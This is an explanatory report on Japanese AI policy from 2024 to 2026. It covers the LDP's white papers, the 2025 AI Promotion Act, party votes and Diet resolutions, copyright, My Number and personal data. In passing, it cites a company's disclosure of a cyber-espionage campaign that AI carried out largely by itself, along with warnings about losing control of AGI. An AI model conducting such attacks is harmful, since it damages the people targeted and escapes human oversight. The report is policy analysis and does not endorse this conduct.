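# How Japan's opposition and smaller parties differed from the LDP on AI policy, 2024–2025

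## What did the LDP's digital headquarters want, and what did the 2025 AI law do?

On 28 May 2025, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the country's first general law on artificial intelligence, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology (AI Promotion Act). The Act creates a cabinet-level headquarters for AI policy, provides for a national plan and guidelines, and directs businesses to cooperate, but contains no fines. Much of the thinking behind it came from a policy body inside the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

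The LDP is a conservative party that has led almost every Japanese government since 1955. The Constitutional Democratic Party, on the centre-left, was the largest opposition party in 2024 and 2025. Komeito is a centrist party with roots in the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai. Nippon Ishin no Kai, or Ishin, grew out of Osaka politics and favours smaller government. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and novelist, founded Team Mirai, the newest of the five, in May 2025. Ishin replaced Komeito as the LDP's coalition partner during the period, so whether either party was in opposition depends on the date.

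- Until October 2024: the LDP and Komeito govern with a majority in both houses.
- 27 October 2024: the coalition loses its majority in the House of Representatives, the lower house, and stays in office as a minority government.
- 28 May 2025: the AI Promotion Act passes, with Komeito still in government.
- 20 July 2025: the coalition loses its majority in the House of Councillors, the upper house. Team Mirai wins its first seat.
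- October 2025: Komeito leaves the coalition. The LDP signs an agreement with Ishin, and Sanae Takaichi of the LDP becomes prime minister.
- January and February 2026: lower-house members of the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito join in a new party, the Centrist Reform Alliance. The LDP wins a lower-house majority of its own.

The AI bill therefore passed the Diet under a minority government, which needed votes from outside the coalition in the lower house.

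### A party body with a short route to ministers

The LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society is a party organ and has no legal powers. Its AI group, at first a project team and later a subcommittee, has published white papers on AI since 2023. Lawmakers Masaaki Taira and Akihisa Shiozaki helped lead the work, and outside lawyers and academics did part of the drafting.

The headquarters formally presents its papers to the government, and the two also have people in common. On 20 May 2025, eight days before the Act passed, the headquarters presented that year's proposals to Taira, the minister for digital transformation, as the Digital Agency reported in *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). Cabinet Office officials, in turn, took an outline of the first national AI plan to the party's AI group in October 2025 and a full draft in December, before the cabinet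 adopted it. In April 2026 the party was preparing a further request, for 1 trillion yen over five years and 3,000 AI experts, in time for that summer's revision of the plan, according to a Kyodo report cited in Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*.

The party claims that this channel has had great influence. It has called its 2023 white paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI policy and counted most of the paper's recommendations as achieved. Some of this is self-praise, since ministries were working on the same questions. But at least one link between the party's proposals and government action is easy to follow. The AI team issued an urgent proposal in December 2023, and by February 2024 the government had opened an AI Safety Institute, the world's third after those in Britain and the United States.

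### The white paper of April 2024

The Liberal Democratic Party set out its position before the Act most fully in *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), or "AI White Paper 2024: New Strategy for Stage II". The paper's slogan was that Japan should become the world's most "AI-friendly" country, which the party defined as the one that best understands AI and where people can most easily research, develop and deploy it.

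The strategy had two parts, competitiveness and safety, which the party described as complementary. On competitiveness, it wanted the state to provide computing power open to a wide range of developers, a scheme for giving them public-sector data, financial support for data centres, and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer suited to AI as well as simulation. The party also wanted regulators to clarify how existing rules apply to AI, so that firms would not hold back out of uncertainty.

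The safety half covers risks ranging from false outputs and deepfake fraud to job losses, and mentions expert warnings that humans could lose control of artificial general intelligence. The party concluded that such worries must not make Japan hesitate. It chose soft law, meaning guidance that firms follow voluntarily, because it feared that rigid rules would lag behind the technology. It wanted hard law, meaning binding rules with legal consequences, kept to the necessary minimum.

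Within that minimum, the party still recommended that the government create a legal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks. It wrote that developers of dangerous systems should have some safety and transparency duties, and it pointed to a specific text as the starting point.

### The draft of February 2024

A volunteer working group presented that text, a slide deck, to the party's AI team on 16 February 2024. Its named authors are four practising lawyers and a law professor, none of them a member of the Diet. The deck, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024), proposed a "Basic Act for Promoting Responsible AI" aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

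Their argument was mainly about the government's access to information. They wrote that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules while Japan relied on guidelines, and they saw two risks in this. First, a company from a country outside the international frameworks might offer a powerful model in Japan, and the government would have no means of learning how the model worked, what data had gone into it or how well the company protected it. Second, an American or European model might cause trouble, and its developer would attend first to the regulators with legal powers over it. The Japanese government would get the facts later and in less detail, and the damage could spread in the meantime.

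The remedy had several steps. The state would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale or of a certain purpose. Those developers would then owe seven duties:

- to test models in especially high-risk areas, using both internal and external testers;
- to share information on risks with other companies and with the government;
- to invest in cybersecurity that protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
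- to have outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
- to support research on the risks of AI to society.

The listed duties follow the voluntary commitments that large American developers made in 2023, but would be legally binding. The law would state each duty in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, an arrangement described in the proposal as co-regulation. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute. The government could publish its assessment, demand corrections, require further reports and inspect premises. Violations could lead to surcharges and criminal penalties. The proposal left open the size of these penalties and the harder question of how to measure "scale".

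The LDP asked the government to build on the draft's "thinking", but did not adopt the draft clause by clause. It also printed the outline as an annex to the white paper, and devoted one of the five slides in its summary of *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) to it. Going by the slogan and the weight of the spending requests, "promotion first" fairly describes the party's priorities in 2024. It does not fully describe the party's position on regulation, because the party was then asking for binding duties on a small number of developers.

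### How the duties fell away

The government set up an AI Institutional Study Group in July 2024 to decide whether Japan needed a law. The group heard from 15 companies, researchers and other witnesses, and published a draft on 26 December. A four-week consultation brought 4,557 comments, more than 4,000 of them from individuals. About three-quarters of the individuals' comments dealt with disinformation, regulation and similar matters. Companies and associations mostly asked that government inquiries and certification schemes not be excessive.

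The final text, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), or "Interim Report", came out on 4 February 2025. It starts from the position that the law should regulate only where voluntary effort cannot be expected to work. The group reasoned that Japanese firms take compliance seriously, so a new rule might make them more cautious than intended and slow down research. For the same reason, it thought a law that simply stated a duty could have some effect without penalties. It also doubted the 2024 draft's threshold based on scale, which might cover the wrong models because developers were now building strong ones that did not depend on size.

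The group wanted a statute to provide for a central AI policy body, a national strategy and a basis for government inquiries, including the ability to ask foreign companies for information. For everything else, it looked to existing law. It matched each known risk to statutes already in force, such as the Penal Code and the Copyright Act, except the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence.

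Three of the five people who wrote the February 2024 draft took part in this process. Naoto Ikugai and Keiji Tonomura sat in the study group, and Atsushi Okada sat on its parent body, the AI Strategy Council. The government therefore had advisers who had drafted a stricter option, but it chose a lighter one. The change of president in Washington does not quite explain that choice. Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's AI order, one of the foreign examples on which the February 2024 draft had relied, on 20 January 2025. The study group had already published its light-touch draft in December, and officials told its last meeting that later edits had not altered the substance.

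That meeting also shows that the government had adopted the party's language. The minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), record that Taira, speaking as digital minister, called the aim of becoming the most "AI-friendly" country an unshakeable basic stance. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge of the bill, promised to introduce it in the Diet session then under way. One expert, however, argued that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

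The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025. Kiuchi later confirmed to the AI Strategy Council that it was based on the interim report, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Cabinet Office's one-page outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, justified it on two grounds. Only 9 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, against 46 per cent in the United States. In a survey, 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use and 77 per cent wanted regulation, figures that could also have supported a much stricter bill.

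### What the Act contains

Most of the Act's 28 articles are instructions to the government. The English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has no risk categories, banned uses or separate class of frontier developers.

The law's central body is the AI Strategic Headquarters (Articles 19 to 28), a government body separate from the LDP's party headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and all cabinet ministers are members. It can request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments, and can ask anyone else for help where "particularly necessary". It first met on 12 September 2025.

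The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopts (Article 18). The first plan dates from 23 December 2025. The title of the opening chapter in its English version uses the LDP's slogan, "the most AI-friendly country in the world" (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026).

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The guidelines, published on 19 December 2025, recommend a risk-based approach, in which precautions increase with the harm a use of AI could do. *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the law firm White & Case, counts foreign companies among those the guidelines address.

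Article 7 is the important provision for businesses. It encourages companies that develop, provide or use AI to "endeavor" to make active use of it, and it states that they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Article 16 describes some of these measures. The government gathers information on AI at home and abroad, analyses cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice to those involved.

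If a company refuses to cooperate, officials cannot fine it under this Act, but they can still advise it, tell the public what they know or use another law, such as those on personal data or copyright. In 2024 the LDP's digital headquarters wanted the government to be able to find out what was happening inside a powerful model. The Act has the same purpose but relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Further measures could follow, because Article 10 directs the government to take whatever legislative steps its AI measures require, and a supplementary provision obliges it to review the Act as circumstances change.

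Ichikawa (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described Japan's policy as promoting innovation through agile soft law. The budget supports this description. White & Case put the government's draft AI spending for fiscal 2026 at 502.7 billion yen, including 455.9 billion for strengthening Japan's capacity to develop AI and 1.1 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the total, for AI governance. Guidelines cost far less than computing power, so the ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, but it does show that the government's main spending priority was AI development.

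### The party revises its line

On 19 May 2026, less than a year after the Act passed, the LDP's AI subcommittee published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026). The paper is still largely about growth. It calls for an "AI-driven nation" and relies on a revision of the personal-data law, then before the Diet, to open more private data to developers. But in its chapter on trust, the party asked the Cabinet Office to consider more effective measures, including penalties, against malicious businesses that ignore requests under Article 16. It also wanted continued study of whether developers of AI that serves as social infrastructure should have to report on their safety arrangements. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026), a regulatory news summary, also highlighted the possible fines.

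The reasons are close to those of February 2024. The party warned that Japan must not be worse informed in an emergency than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments have wider powers to obtain information. But the technology had changed. The party cited the AI company Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 of a cyber-espionage campaign that AI had carried out largely by itself, and the company's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release because it could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The party concluded that lawmakers should stop waiting for serious accidents before starting work on legislation. The interim report had advised nearly the opposite, recommending that lawmakers consider new rules once new risks had emerged and existing law had failed to deal with them.

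In the same chapter the party described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the AI Promotion Act. The English edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), states that the legal framework the party had proposed "took shape" in the Act. This gives the draft too much credit, because the Act kept its promotional part and the idea of government inquiries but dropped designation, the seven duties, inspections and penalties. Ikugai, Okada and Tonomura were again members of the party's working group in 2026, which may help explain why parts of their scheme came back.

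The proposals for penalties and a reporting duty came back in a weaker form. The penalties under discussion would punish a refusal to answer the government, whereas the 2024 draft would also have punished a failure to test or secure a model. The reporting duty is only a subject for study. The government still aims to make Japan the most AI-friendly country, a goal it repeated in the revised Basic Plan of July 2026 (Cabinet Office, 2026). The Diet would have to vote to amend the Act before anyone could be fined for ignoring Article 16.

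## How did the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Ishin respond to the AI bill?

The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Ishin all voted for the AI bill. Komeito had little reason not to, because it sat in the cabinet that submitted the bill. The Constitutional Democrats and Ishin were in opposition. The coalition lacked a lower-house majority, which let opposition parties rewrite parts of several other government bills in the same session, but the AI bill passed both houses unamended. The opposition parties put their reservations into two non-binding supplementary resolutions, in which Diet committees asked the government to apply the law in certain ways.

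### The votes

| Stage | Date (2025) | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower house, Cabinet Committee | 18 April | LDP, Komeito, Constitutional Democrats, Ishin | Communists, Reiwa |
| Lower house, full chamber | 24 April | LDP, Komeito, Constitutional Democrats, Ishin and others | Communists, Reiwa |
| Upper house, full chamber | 28 May | LDP, Komeito, Constitutional Democrats, Ishin, Democratic Party for the People | Communists, Reiwa, NHK Party, unaffiliated members |

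*JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), from the Communist Party's English-language news service, Japan Press Weekly, reports the committee vote. The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) lists the parties that supported the bill in the upper house. The Constitutional Democratic Party's annual Diet report (立憲民主党, 2025) names the opponents in the two full-chamber votes. Reiwa Shinsengumi is a small left-wing populist party, and the NHK Party began as a campaign against the public broadcaster. Team Mirai had no seat, so it could not vote.

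The lower-house committee almost certainly adopted its supplementary resolution on 18 April, although the copy circulated by Japan's Cabinet Office is dated 24 April. The committee must have voted before 20 April, when the Communist article appeared. According to the Constitutional Democrats' report, an amendment was filed in the committee on 18 April and the lower house passed the bill on 24 April. Committees adopt supplementary resolutions while they are examining a bill, so the date on the government copy seems to be that of the full-chamber vote.

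### What the debate was about

According to Cabinet Office minutes, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, told the government's AI Strategy Council five days after the bill passed that the main issues in the Diet had been the human-centred approach, innovation policy, the use of AI by national and local government, training, and risks such as deepfakes, bias and discrimination. He did not list penalties or copyright, although the committees dealt with both in their resolutions.

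The government's two reasons for the bill were public anxiety about AI and Japan's slowness in developing and using it. The Constitutional Democrats accepted this diagnosis, and their own report begins its account of the bill with the same two points. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the council, addressed Japan's lag as an expert witness before the lower house. He argued that a country that had digitised less than others had more room to improve.

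The lack of penalties had drawn criticism before the debate began. The Yomiuri newspaper wrote in a March editorial, *AI Bill* (The Japan News, 2025), that the government was still putting development first, and urged ruling and opposition parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective against abuse. A member of the AI Strategy Council defended leaving penalties out at the meeting on 2 June, arguing that even when the law provides for punishment, regulators often hesitate to use strong powers if a new technology raises questions without clear answers. Without penalties, the member argued, officials and companies might both be more willing to bring problems into the open. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told the same meeting that the state would need to use these softer powers when AI infringed people's rights.

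The council member's argument is plausible for companies that want good relations with the government. It is less plausible for anonymous operators of sites that produce sexual deepfakes, or for foreign firms with no office in Japan. Both committees discussed such cases more than once.

### Outright opposition came from the left

Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist member of the lower-house committee, made the clearest case against the bill. He argued that the state should not use AI for military purposes at all, an objection that had little to do with how strictly Japan should regulate AI companies.

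Shiokawa began with the bill's basic principles, which describe AI as an important technology for security. In December 2023 the Japanese and American governments had agreed to joint AI research for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's main defence contractors, had since presented a concept for uncrewed aircraft able to carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa also pointed to an AI-piloted American drone that had received a "fighter" designation in March and that, according to Shiokawa, selected targets by itself with only rough human instructions. Shiokawa argued that a country whose constitution renounces war could not take part in developing such a system.

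A defence ministry official, Masanori Kegoya, replied that the ministry had not yet decided what the Japanese drone would be able to do. Kiuchi said the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Japan Press Weekly reported Shiokawa's objection that this did not rule out weapons in which a human keeps some part in the decision. Shiokawa wanted the government to rule out all military AI.

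Neither committee mentioned military AI in its resolution. The government's first AI Basic Plan, drafted that December, went in the direction the Communists had feared. The Cabinet Office assigned the defence ministry to promote AI to strengthen Japan's defences. The plan also included a commitment to take part in international talks that weigh humanitarian concerns against security.

### The Constitutional Democrats' one amendment

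The Constitutional Democrats thought the bill did not deal adequately with risk. They objected in particular that it did not state the principle that people should be at the centre of AI development and use, and that it contained no explicit measures against pornographic deepfakes, including those of children. They wrote that they voted for the bill after attaching a supplementary resolution on these and other points.

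On 18 April they also filed an amendment with Yushi no Kai, a small group of independents, to replace "responsibility of citizens" with "efforts of citizens". The bill assigned responsibilities to the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and the public, and the amendment would have softened the language about the public. The committee rejected it. It is the only AI amendment among the 24 that the party lists for the session, and it addressed neither of the omissions the party had criticised. No party introduced a rival AI bill. The party's table of the session's business contains dozens of members' bills, on subjects from petrol tax to married couples' surnames, but none with AI in its title.

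The party handled the cyber defence bills, which reached the same committee a few weeks earlier, quite differently. These allowed the government to collect communications data and to disable the servers behind serious cyberattacks. The Constitutional Democrats feared that this would violate the secrecy of communications, which the constitution protects, and that the Diet would have too little control. They drafted changes, negotiated with the other parties and got several of them into the law:

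- a provision on respecting the secrecy of communications;
- a duty on an independent body to report to the Diet on matters such as how many times officials had requested and received approval to disable a server;
- a clause providing for a review after three years.

The lower-house committee added a 14-clause supplementary resolution to the cyber defence bills, and the upper-house committee added one with 23 clauses. These resolutions were in addition to changes to the law, whereas the party obtained only a resolution on AI.

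The bills themselves probably explain part of this. The cyber legislation gave the state intrusive powers, so the opposition could argue that a constitutional right needed protection. The AI bill gave officials few powers that anyone would want to limit, so its critics had to argue for adding to it, which is harder to do in committee at short notice.

An amendment's chances also depended on which parties supported it. Ten of the Constitutional Democrats' 24 amendments passed, and the LDP and Komeito had co-sponsored nine of them. The LDP had co-sponsored none of the 14 that failed or that the party withdrew. The LDP, Komeito, Ishin, the Democratic Party for the People and Yushi no Kai all co-sponsored the cyber amendment, but only Yushi no Kai joined the Constitutional Democrats on the AI amendment. Ishin also supported the AI bill, so the government could pass it without the Constitutional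 Democrats' votes. This gave the largest opposition party less leverage than its 148 lower-house seats suggest.

Komeito and Ishin both supported the AI bill as it stood, and neither joined the attempt to amend it. Both sponsored the cyber amendment in the same session, which shows that they were willing to change government bills, even though Komeito was part of the government.

### What the lower-house committee asked for

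The lower-house resolution has 15 clauses and does not attribute any of them to a particular party. The Constitutional Democrats' account gives reason to link the party to the passages on human-centred AI and sexual deepfakes. The rest is best read as the committee's joint text, and much of it would have suited the LDP. The committee asked for a domestic generative AI service built on Japanese-language models, fewer barriers to start-ups, and public money for research and training.

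Clause 1 addresses the Constitutional Democrats' first complaint. In it, the committee stated that AI development and use should follow the government's existing "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" and must not harm human dignity. The committee also asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which it defined as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. This request was unusual for a parliamentary committee and went further than anything in the bill, but the committee attached no budget, institution or deadline to it.

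In clause 2, the committee asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI in Japan, as well as minimising risks, when writing its plan and guidelines. This reinforces the bill's existing emphasis.

On sexual deepfakes (clause 4), the committee wanted strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and stronger requests to websites to remove illegal material. It also asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results. The clause does not ask for a new criminal offence, so a victim whose case fell outside existing law would have to wait for the outcome of the study.

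Clause 9 reflects both sides of the argument over enforcement. It calls on officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy burdens or excessive demands for disclosure when they investigate or advise companies. But if a company ignores guidance and a serious risk could arise, it calls on the government to consider what effective measures it could take, and then take the necessary steps. The committee did not mention fines, but among texts the Diet adopted, this was the closest any of the bill's supporters came to reopening the question of penalties.

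Under Clause 14, the government should consider risk-based regulation, including binding measures, if a new risk emerges that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance. Like the government's study group, the committee preferred to legislate after a gap had appeared. That may be good enough for a slow-moving harm such as bias in hiring software, but if the harm is sudden and severe, the law would come too late to prevent it.

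In clause 15, the committee asked the government to consider new laws, if needed, against infringement of intellectual property and of publicity rights, which protect the commercial use of a person's name or likeness.

### What the upper house added

The upper-house Cabinet Committee adopted its own resolution on 27 May, the day before the final vote. The text, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, has 20 clauses. It keeps nearly everything from the lower house and splits two of the earlier clauses in two. Three clauses are entirely new:

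- The government should analyse how AI affects jobs and inequality, and support retraining and new industries (clause 4).
- It should plan data centres around the electricity supply, reduce their environmental impact and consider how operators can keep residents informed about lost sunlight and waste heat (clause 9).
- It should promote technology that reduces discrimination and false information, and encourage companies to be transparent and prevent inappropriate outputs (clause 12).

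The committee also strengthened some of the existing requests. It asked the government to make it easier for victims of sexual deepfakes to file criminal complaints, and to prevent new cases through education. It asked public bodies not to let efficiency gains from AI lead to easy staff cuts, and said any work on intellectual property should give particular weight to protecting rights holders.

The most significant change concerned enforcement. The lower house had asked for effective measures against uncooperative companies only where there was a serious risk. The upper house dropped that condition and added foreign companies to the clause. It also called for a system to detect accidents early, with companies and the government sharing information routinely, not only after an accident. The lawyers behind the LDP's 2024 draft had wanted something similar, but had proposed legal duties to achieve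 it.

### What became of the requests

The Basic Plan of December 2025 was the government's first major opportunity to act on these requests. The table compares the requests with the draft plan that the Cabinet Office submitted to the AI Strategic Headquarters that month.

| Committees' request | Basic Plan, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Human-centred principles | Included among the plan's three main principles |
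| Alignment research | Not mentioned |
| Action on sexual deepfakes | Studies of deepfakes in general, and support for watermarking and detection; nothing specific to sexual images |
| Effective measures against firms that ignore guidance | None, and no penalties |
| Risk-based regulation if new risks appear | Yearly revision of the plan, but no procedure for moving to binding rules |
| Protection of creators' rights | Payment to rights holders promoted, and advice services for infringement cases |
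| Study of effects on jobs | Research into where AI replaces workers and where it assists them, with retraining |
| Data centres that fit local communities | Construction and power supply covered; residents' concerns not mentioned |
| No easy staff cuts in public bodies | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts to advise the headquarters | Expert panel given a role in monitoring and revising the plan |

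The government did more on requests that fitted its existing plans, but even there it is hard to credit the resolutions. The human-centred principles are a government document from 2019, and ministers had their own reasons to study jobs and deepfakes. The plan's most concrete step on safety, immediately increasing the AI Safety Institute's staff to about double its current size, was not among the requests in either resolution. The plan uses the British institute, which has more than 200 people, as its benchmark.

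Requests that would have burdened companies or limited what the state could do with AI made less progress. The Constitutional Democrats got the human-centred principle into the plan, but not a specific commitment on sexual deepfakes, the more practical of their two demands. Members can quote a resolution when they question a minister, and officials did circulate the lower-house text as reference material. But the resolution contains no deadline for members to enforce, and several clauses allow the government to comply by considering a matter and deciding that no action is necessary.

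Within a year, the LDP proposed that the government consider penalties for uncooperative companies. Both committees had asked for a similar study in the spring of 2025. The LDP panel behind the proposal also wanted a more active approach to operators that repeatedly produce material that infringes copyright, according to an Asia Today report carried by the Miami Herald in April 2026.

Binding rules on AI have meanwhile begun to appear in other laws. From 1 March 2027, the amended election law will require people who distribute election material online to label images and video they have made or altered with AI, according to a government outline. The rule exempts minor edits, and illustrations or animation that nobody would mistake for real footage. Large platforms will have to take steps against information that could damage the fairness of an election.

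## Where did these three parties stand on creators' rights, My Number and personal data?

The AI Promotion Act left most concrete disputes about AI to other laws, and the parties agreed less on those. On copyright, Komeito stayed close to the government's position, while smaller left-wing parties demanded new legislation. On digital government, the Constitutional Democrats supported most bills but attached conditions. In July 2026 the LDP and Ishin voted for a bill that lets companies use personal data for AI development without people's consent, and the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito voted against it.

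### Creators' rights and Article 30-4

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows developers to train AI on books, pictures and recordings without asking the rights holders. This permission has limits:

- The purpose must not be to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work, or to let others enjoy them.
- The use must not go beyond what the purpose requires.
- The use must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests, given the type of work and the way the developer uses it.

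A developer who copies thousands of novels to teach a model patterns in language would usually meet the first condition, because nobody is reading the novels for the story, but not if the developer wants the model to reproduce passages for readers. Developers generally need permission for uses outside these limits.

The Japan Actors Union, a performers' cooperative, thought the limits were of little use in practice. In its February 2024 comments on the government's draft guidance on AI and copyright, the union pointed out that whether a use has unreasonably harmed someone becomes clear only afterwards. It wanted a separate AI law or a heavily rewritten Copyright Act to make developers and users settle the question in advance.

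Before the October 2024 lower-house election, the union asked political parties what they thought of voices, images and video that AI generates without rights holders' permission, whether the Diet should amend the law that allows training without permission, and whether Japan needed legislation against infringement by generative AI.

Komeito, then in government, replied on 22 October and neither supported nor ruled out an amendment. It explained the limits in Article 30-4, referred to guidance from a government council, and promised more discussion if necessary. The most specific idea it raised was the European Union's rule, which lets rights holders exclude their works from commercial training if they take appropriate steps, but lets researchers use the works regardless. Komeito said it would consider measures with such examples in mind. An opt-out of this kind would let actors and publishers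 refuse, but would leave it to them to act.

On infringement, Komeito favoured combining existing intellectual property law, technical measures and contracts that pay rights holders, as did a government study panel. But at the end of its reply, the party went well beyond government policy by calling for a new legal system for AI, including comprehensive regulation of high risks, particularly to life and human rights. Four months later, the cabinet in which Komeito sat submitted an AI bill with no risk categories, and Komeito voted for it. The bill fell far short of what the party had called for, even allowing for the compromises of coalition and the fact that the reply was a statement of intent made five days before an election.

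Three smaller parties gave firmer answers. The Communists wrote that an amendment was of course necessary, and proposed a Japanese AI regulation act with strict controls based on risk. The Social Democrats, a small left-wing party, wanted clearer criteria for infringement and wanted the law to protect privacy when developers collect performers' work and voices.

Reiwa Shinsengumi challenged the reasoning behind Article 30-4 most directly. It argued that most developers collect data to sell something, so the law should treat training and generation as one activity. Companies would then be unable to defend training by pointing out that no one enjoys the works at that stage. Reiwa also cited a survey of 26,891 creators by an association of arts workers, in which 93.8 per cent were anxious about infringement and other harms from AI and 58.5 per cent feared losing work.

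It is unclear whether the LDP, the Constitutional Democrats or Ishin replied to the union. The LDP recognised copyright as a safety issue, placing it alongside disinformation in the safety chapter of its 2024 white paper. The committee requests on intellectual property that accompanied the AI bill were joint texts, so they do not show what the Constitutional Democrats or Ishin thought of Article 30-4.

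### My Number and digital government

My Number is Japan's national identification number, and much of the country's digital government relies on the card that carries it. The Constitutional Democrats supported wider use of the number, with reservations. In their 2025 Diet report, they gave the government's digital policy some credit for its aims and convenience, but criticised badly designed systems, weak protection of personal data and a lack of public understanding.

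One bill that year allowed officials to use My Number in procedures for more professional qualifications. The Constitutional Democrats agreed with its purpose but saw little need to extend the use of My Number to business registrations that were not national qualifications. They also wanted the national government to pay for the necessary changes to computer systems. They put these points into a supplementary resolution and voted for the bill, as they did with the AI bill in the same session.

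The party had treated a broader digital bill in much the same way a year earlier. According to its 2024 Diet report, the party asked the government to keep analogue procedures alongside digital ones so that nobody would be left behind. Its digital policy team also held hearings on crimes in which people used forged My Number cards to take over victims' smartphones.

The Constitutional Democrats were less accommodating about the government's plan to replace paper health insurance cards with the My Number card. In the autumn of 2023 they submitted a bill to delay the end of the paper cards, and they submitted it again in November 2024, shortly before the change. The party also called it a "combined use" bill. This was consistent with its support for wider use of My Number, because it objected to removing the paper alternative. Komeito was in government with the LDP both times, so it shared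 responsibility for the policy the bill was meant to delay.

The Constitutional Democrats called for legislation on online voting, consideration of online sittings in the Diet and local assemblies, and digital systems through which residents could help make policy. Team Mirai also called for online voting in its 2025 election bulletin.

Interest in a more digital Diet extended beyond the opposition. In July 2026 a cross-party study group on AI and democracy published proposals for reforming the Diet, which the LDP's Masaaki Taira posted on his website. The group complained that the Diet still relied on printed papers, phone calls and faxes, which took up staff time needed for policy work. It noted that some local assemblies were ahead, including those that had changed their rules to let members with an infectious illness ask questions online.

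Komeito's official election bulletin in 2024 mentioned digital technology in transport and farming, and online medical consultations, but not AI or My Number. The bulletin is only about a page long and mostly covers political funding, family policy, prices and disaster preparation. The omission suggests that My Number was not a campaign priority, but it does not show where the party stood on insurance cards or online voting.

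### Ishin's proposal for AI in schools

Nippon Ishin no Kai's *AI for Education* (2026) set out the party's approach to AI in schools in some detail. Addressed to the education minister, Yohei Matsumoto, it proposed much wider use of generative AI and clearer rules on how pupils should use it. Ishin made the proposal on 18 June 2026, eight months after joining the LDP in government, so it is not evidence of what the party wanted in opposition in 2024 and 2025.

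Ishin wanted each pupil to have, in effect, an AI tutor. Pupils would work at their own pace and find out which study methods suited them. The party gave the example of Sota Fujii, a champion of the Japanese board game shogi who had used AI to improve his play. But it warned that some pupils were getting AI to do their homework and had stopped thinking for themselves. It cited an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey as evidence that using AI badly can leave students with lower marks than not using it.

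Ishin's main complaint was about the education ministry's guideline of December 2024. The guideline tells schools to deal with risks and to check that AI serves an educational purpose. Ishin compared this to telling people to drive safely on an unpaved road without guardrails, since the result depended on each teacher's skill. It wanted the ministry to revise the guideline quickly and to work with AI companies, textbook publishers and teachers on more specific measures:

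- a clear indication of when AI helps pupils and when they should not use it;
- AI products that suit a child's stage of development and do not readily give away answers;
- textbooks with more questions that require deeper thought;
- digital textbooks and AI exercises that work well together.

The second of these would affect how companies design their products, so it is more demanding than a call for better teacher training. Yet Ishin did not ask for penalties or a new legal duty on AI companies. Like the LDP, it wanted rapid adoption and expected guidance and cooperation to deal with the risks. Ishin differed in being more specific, so a teacher or a software company could act on its list more easily than on a general instruction to take care.

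Ishin also asked the ministry to prepare shared educational data and explore a specialised AI for schools, possibly built on a Japanese model. It did not discuss what consent pupils or parents should give if any of that data were personal. The Diet was already considering a broader bill on when AI developers need consent.

### The personal-data vote of July 2026

Before its 2026 revision, Japan's personal information law generally required a company to get a person's consent before obtaining sensitive information, such as a medical history, criminal record or religious belief, or passing personal data to another organisation. The revision, which the Diet passed on 10 July 2026, makes an exception for producing statistics, a category that includes some AI development.

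The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, explained the exception in a paper of 1 October 2026. Developers may collect sensitive information that is already public, for instance by gathering it automatically from websites, and companies may give developers personal data that is not public. Neither needs the consent of the people concerned, provided that the data is used only to produce statistics or an AI model with no remaining link to specific individuals. The revision widens a similar exception for data held by public bodies.

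The exception has several conditions. The organisations involved must publish their names and what they plan to make. When one company supplies data to another, the two must agree in writing that the data will be used only for this purpose. The recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass it on, and must keep it secure, prevent anyone from reconstructing the original data and delete what it no longer needs. Suppliers must remove high-risk data that the project does not need, if technically feasible.

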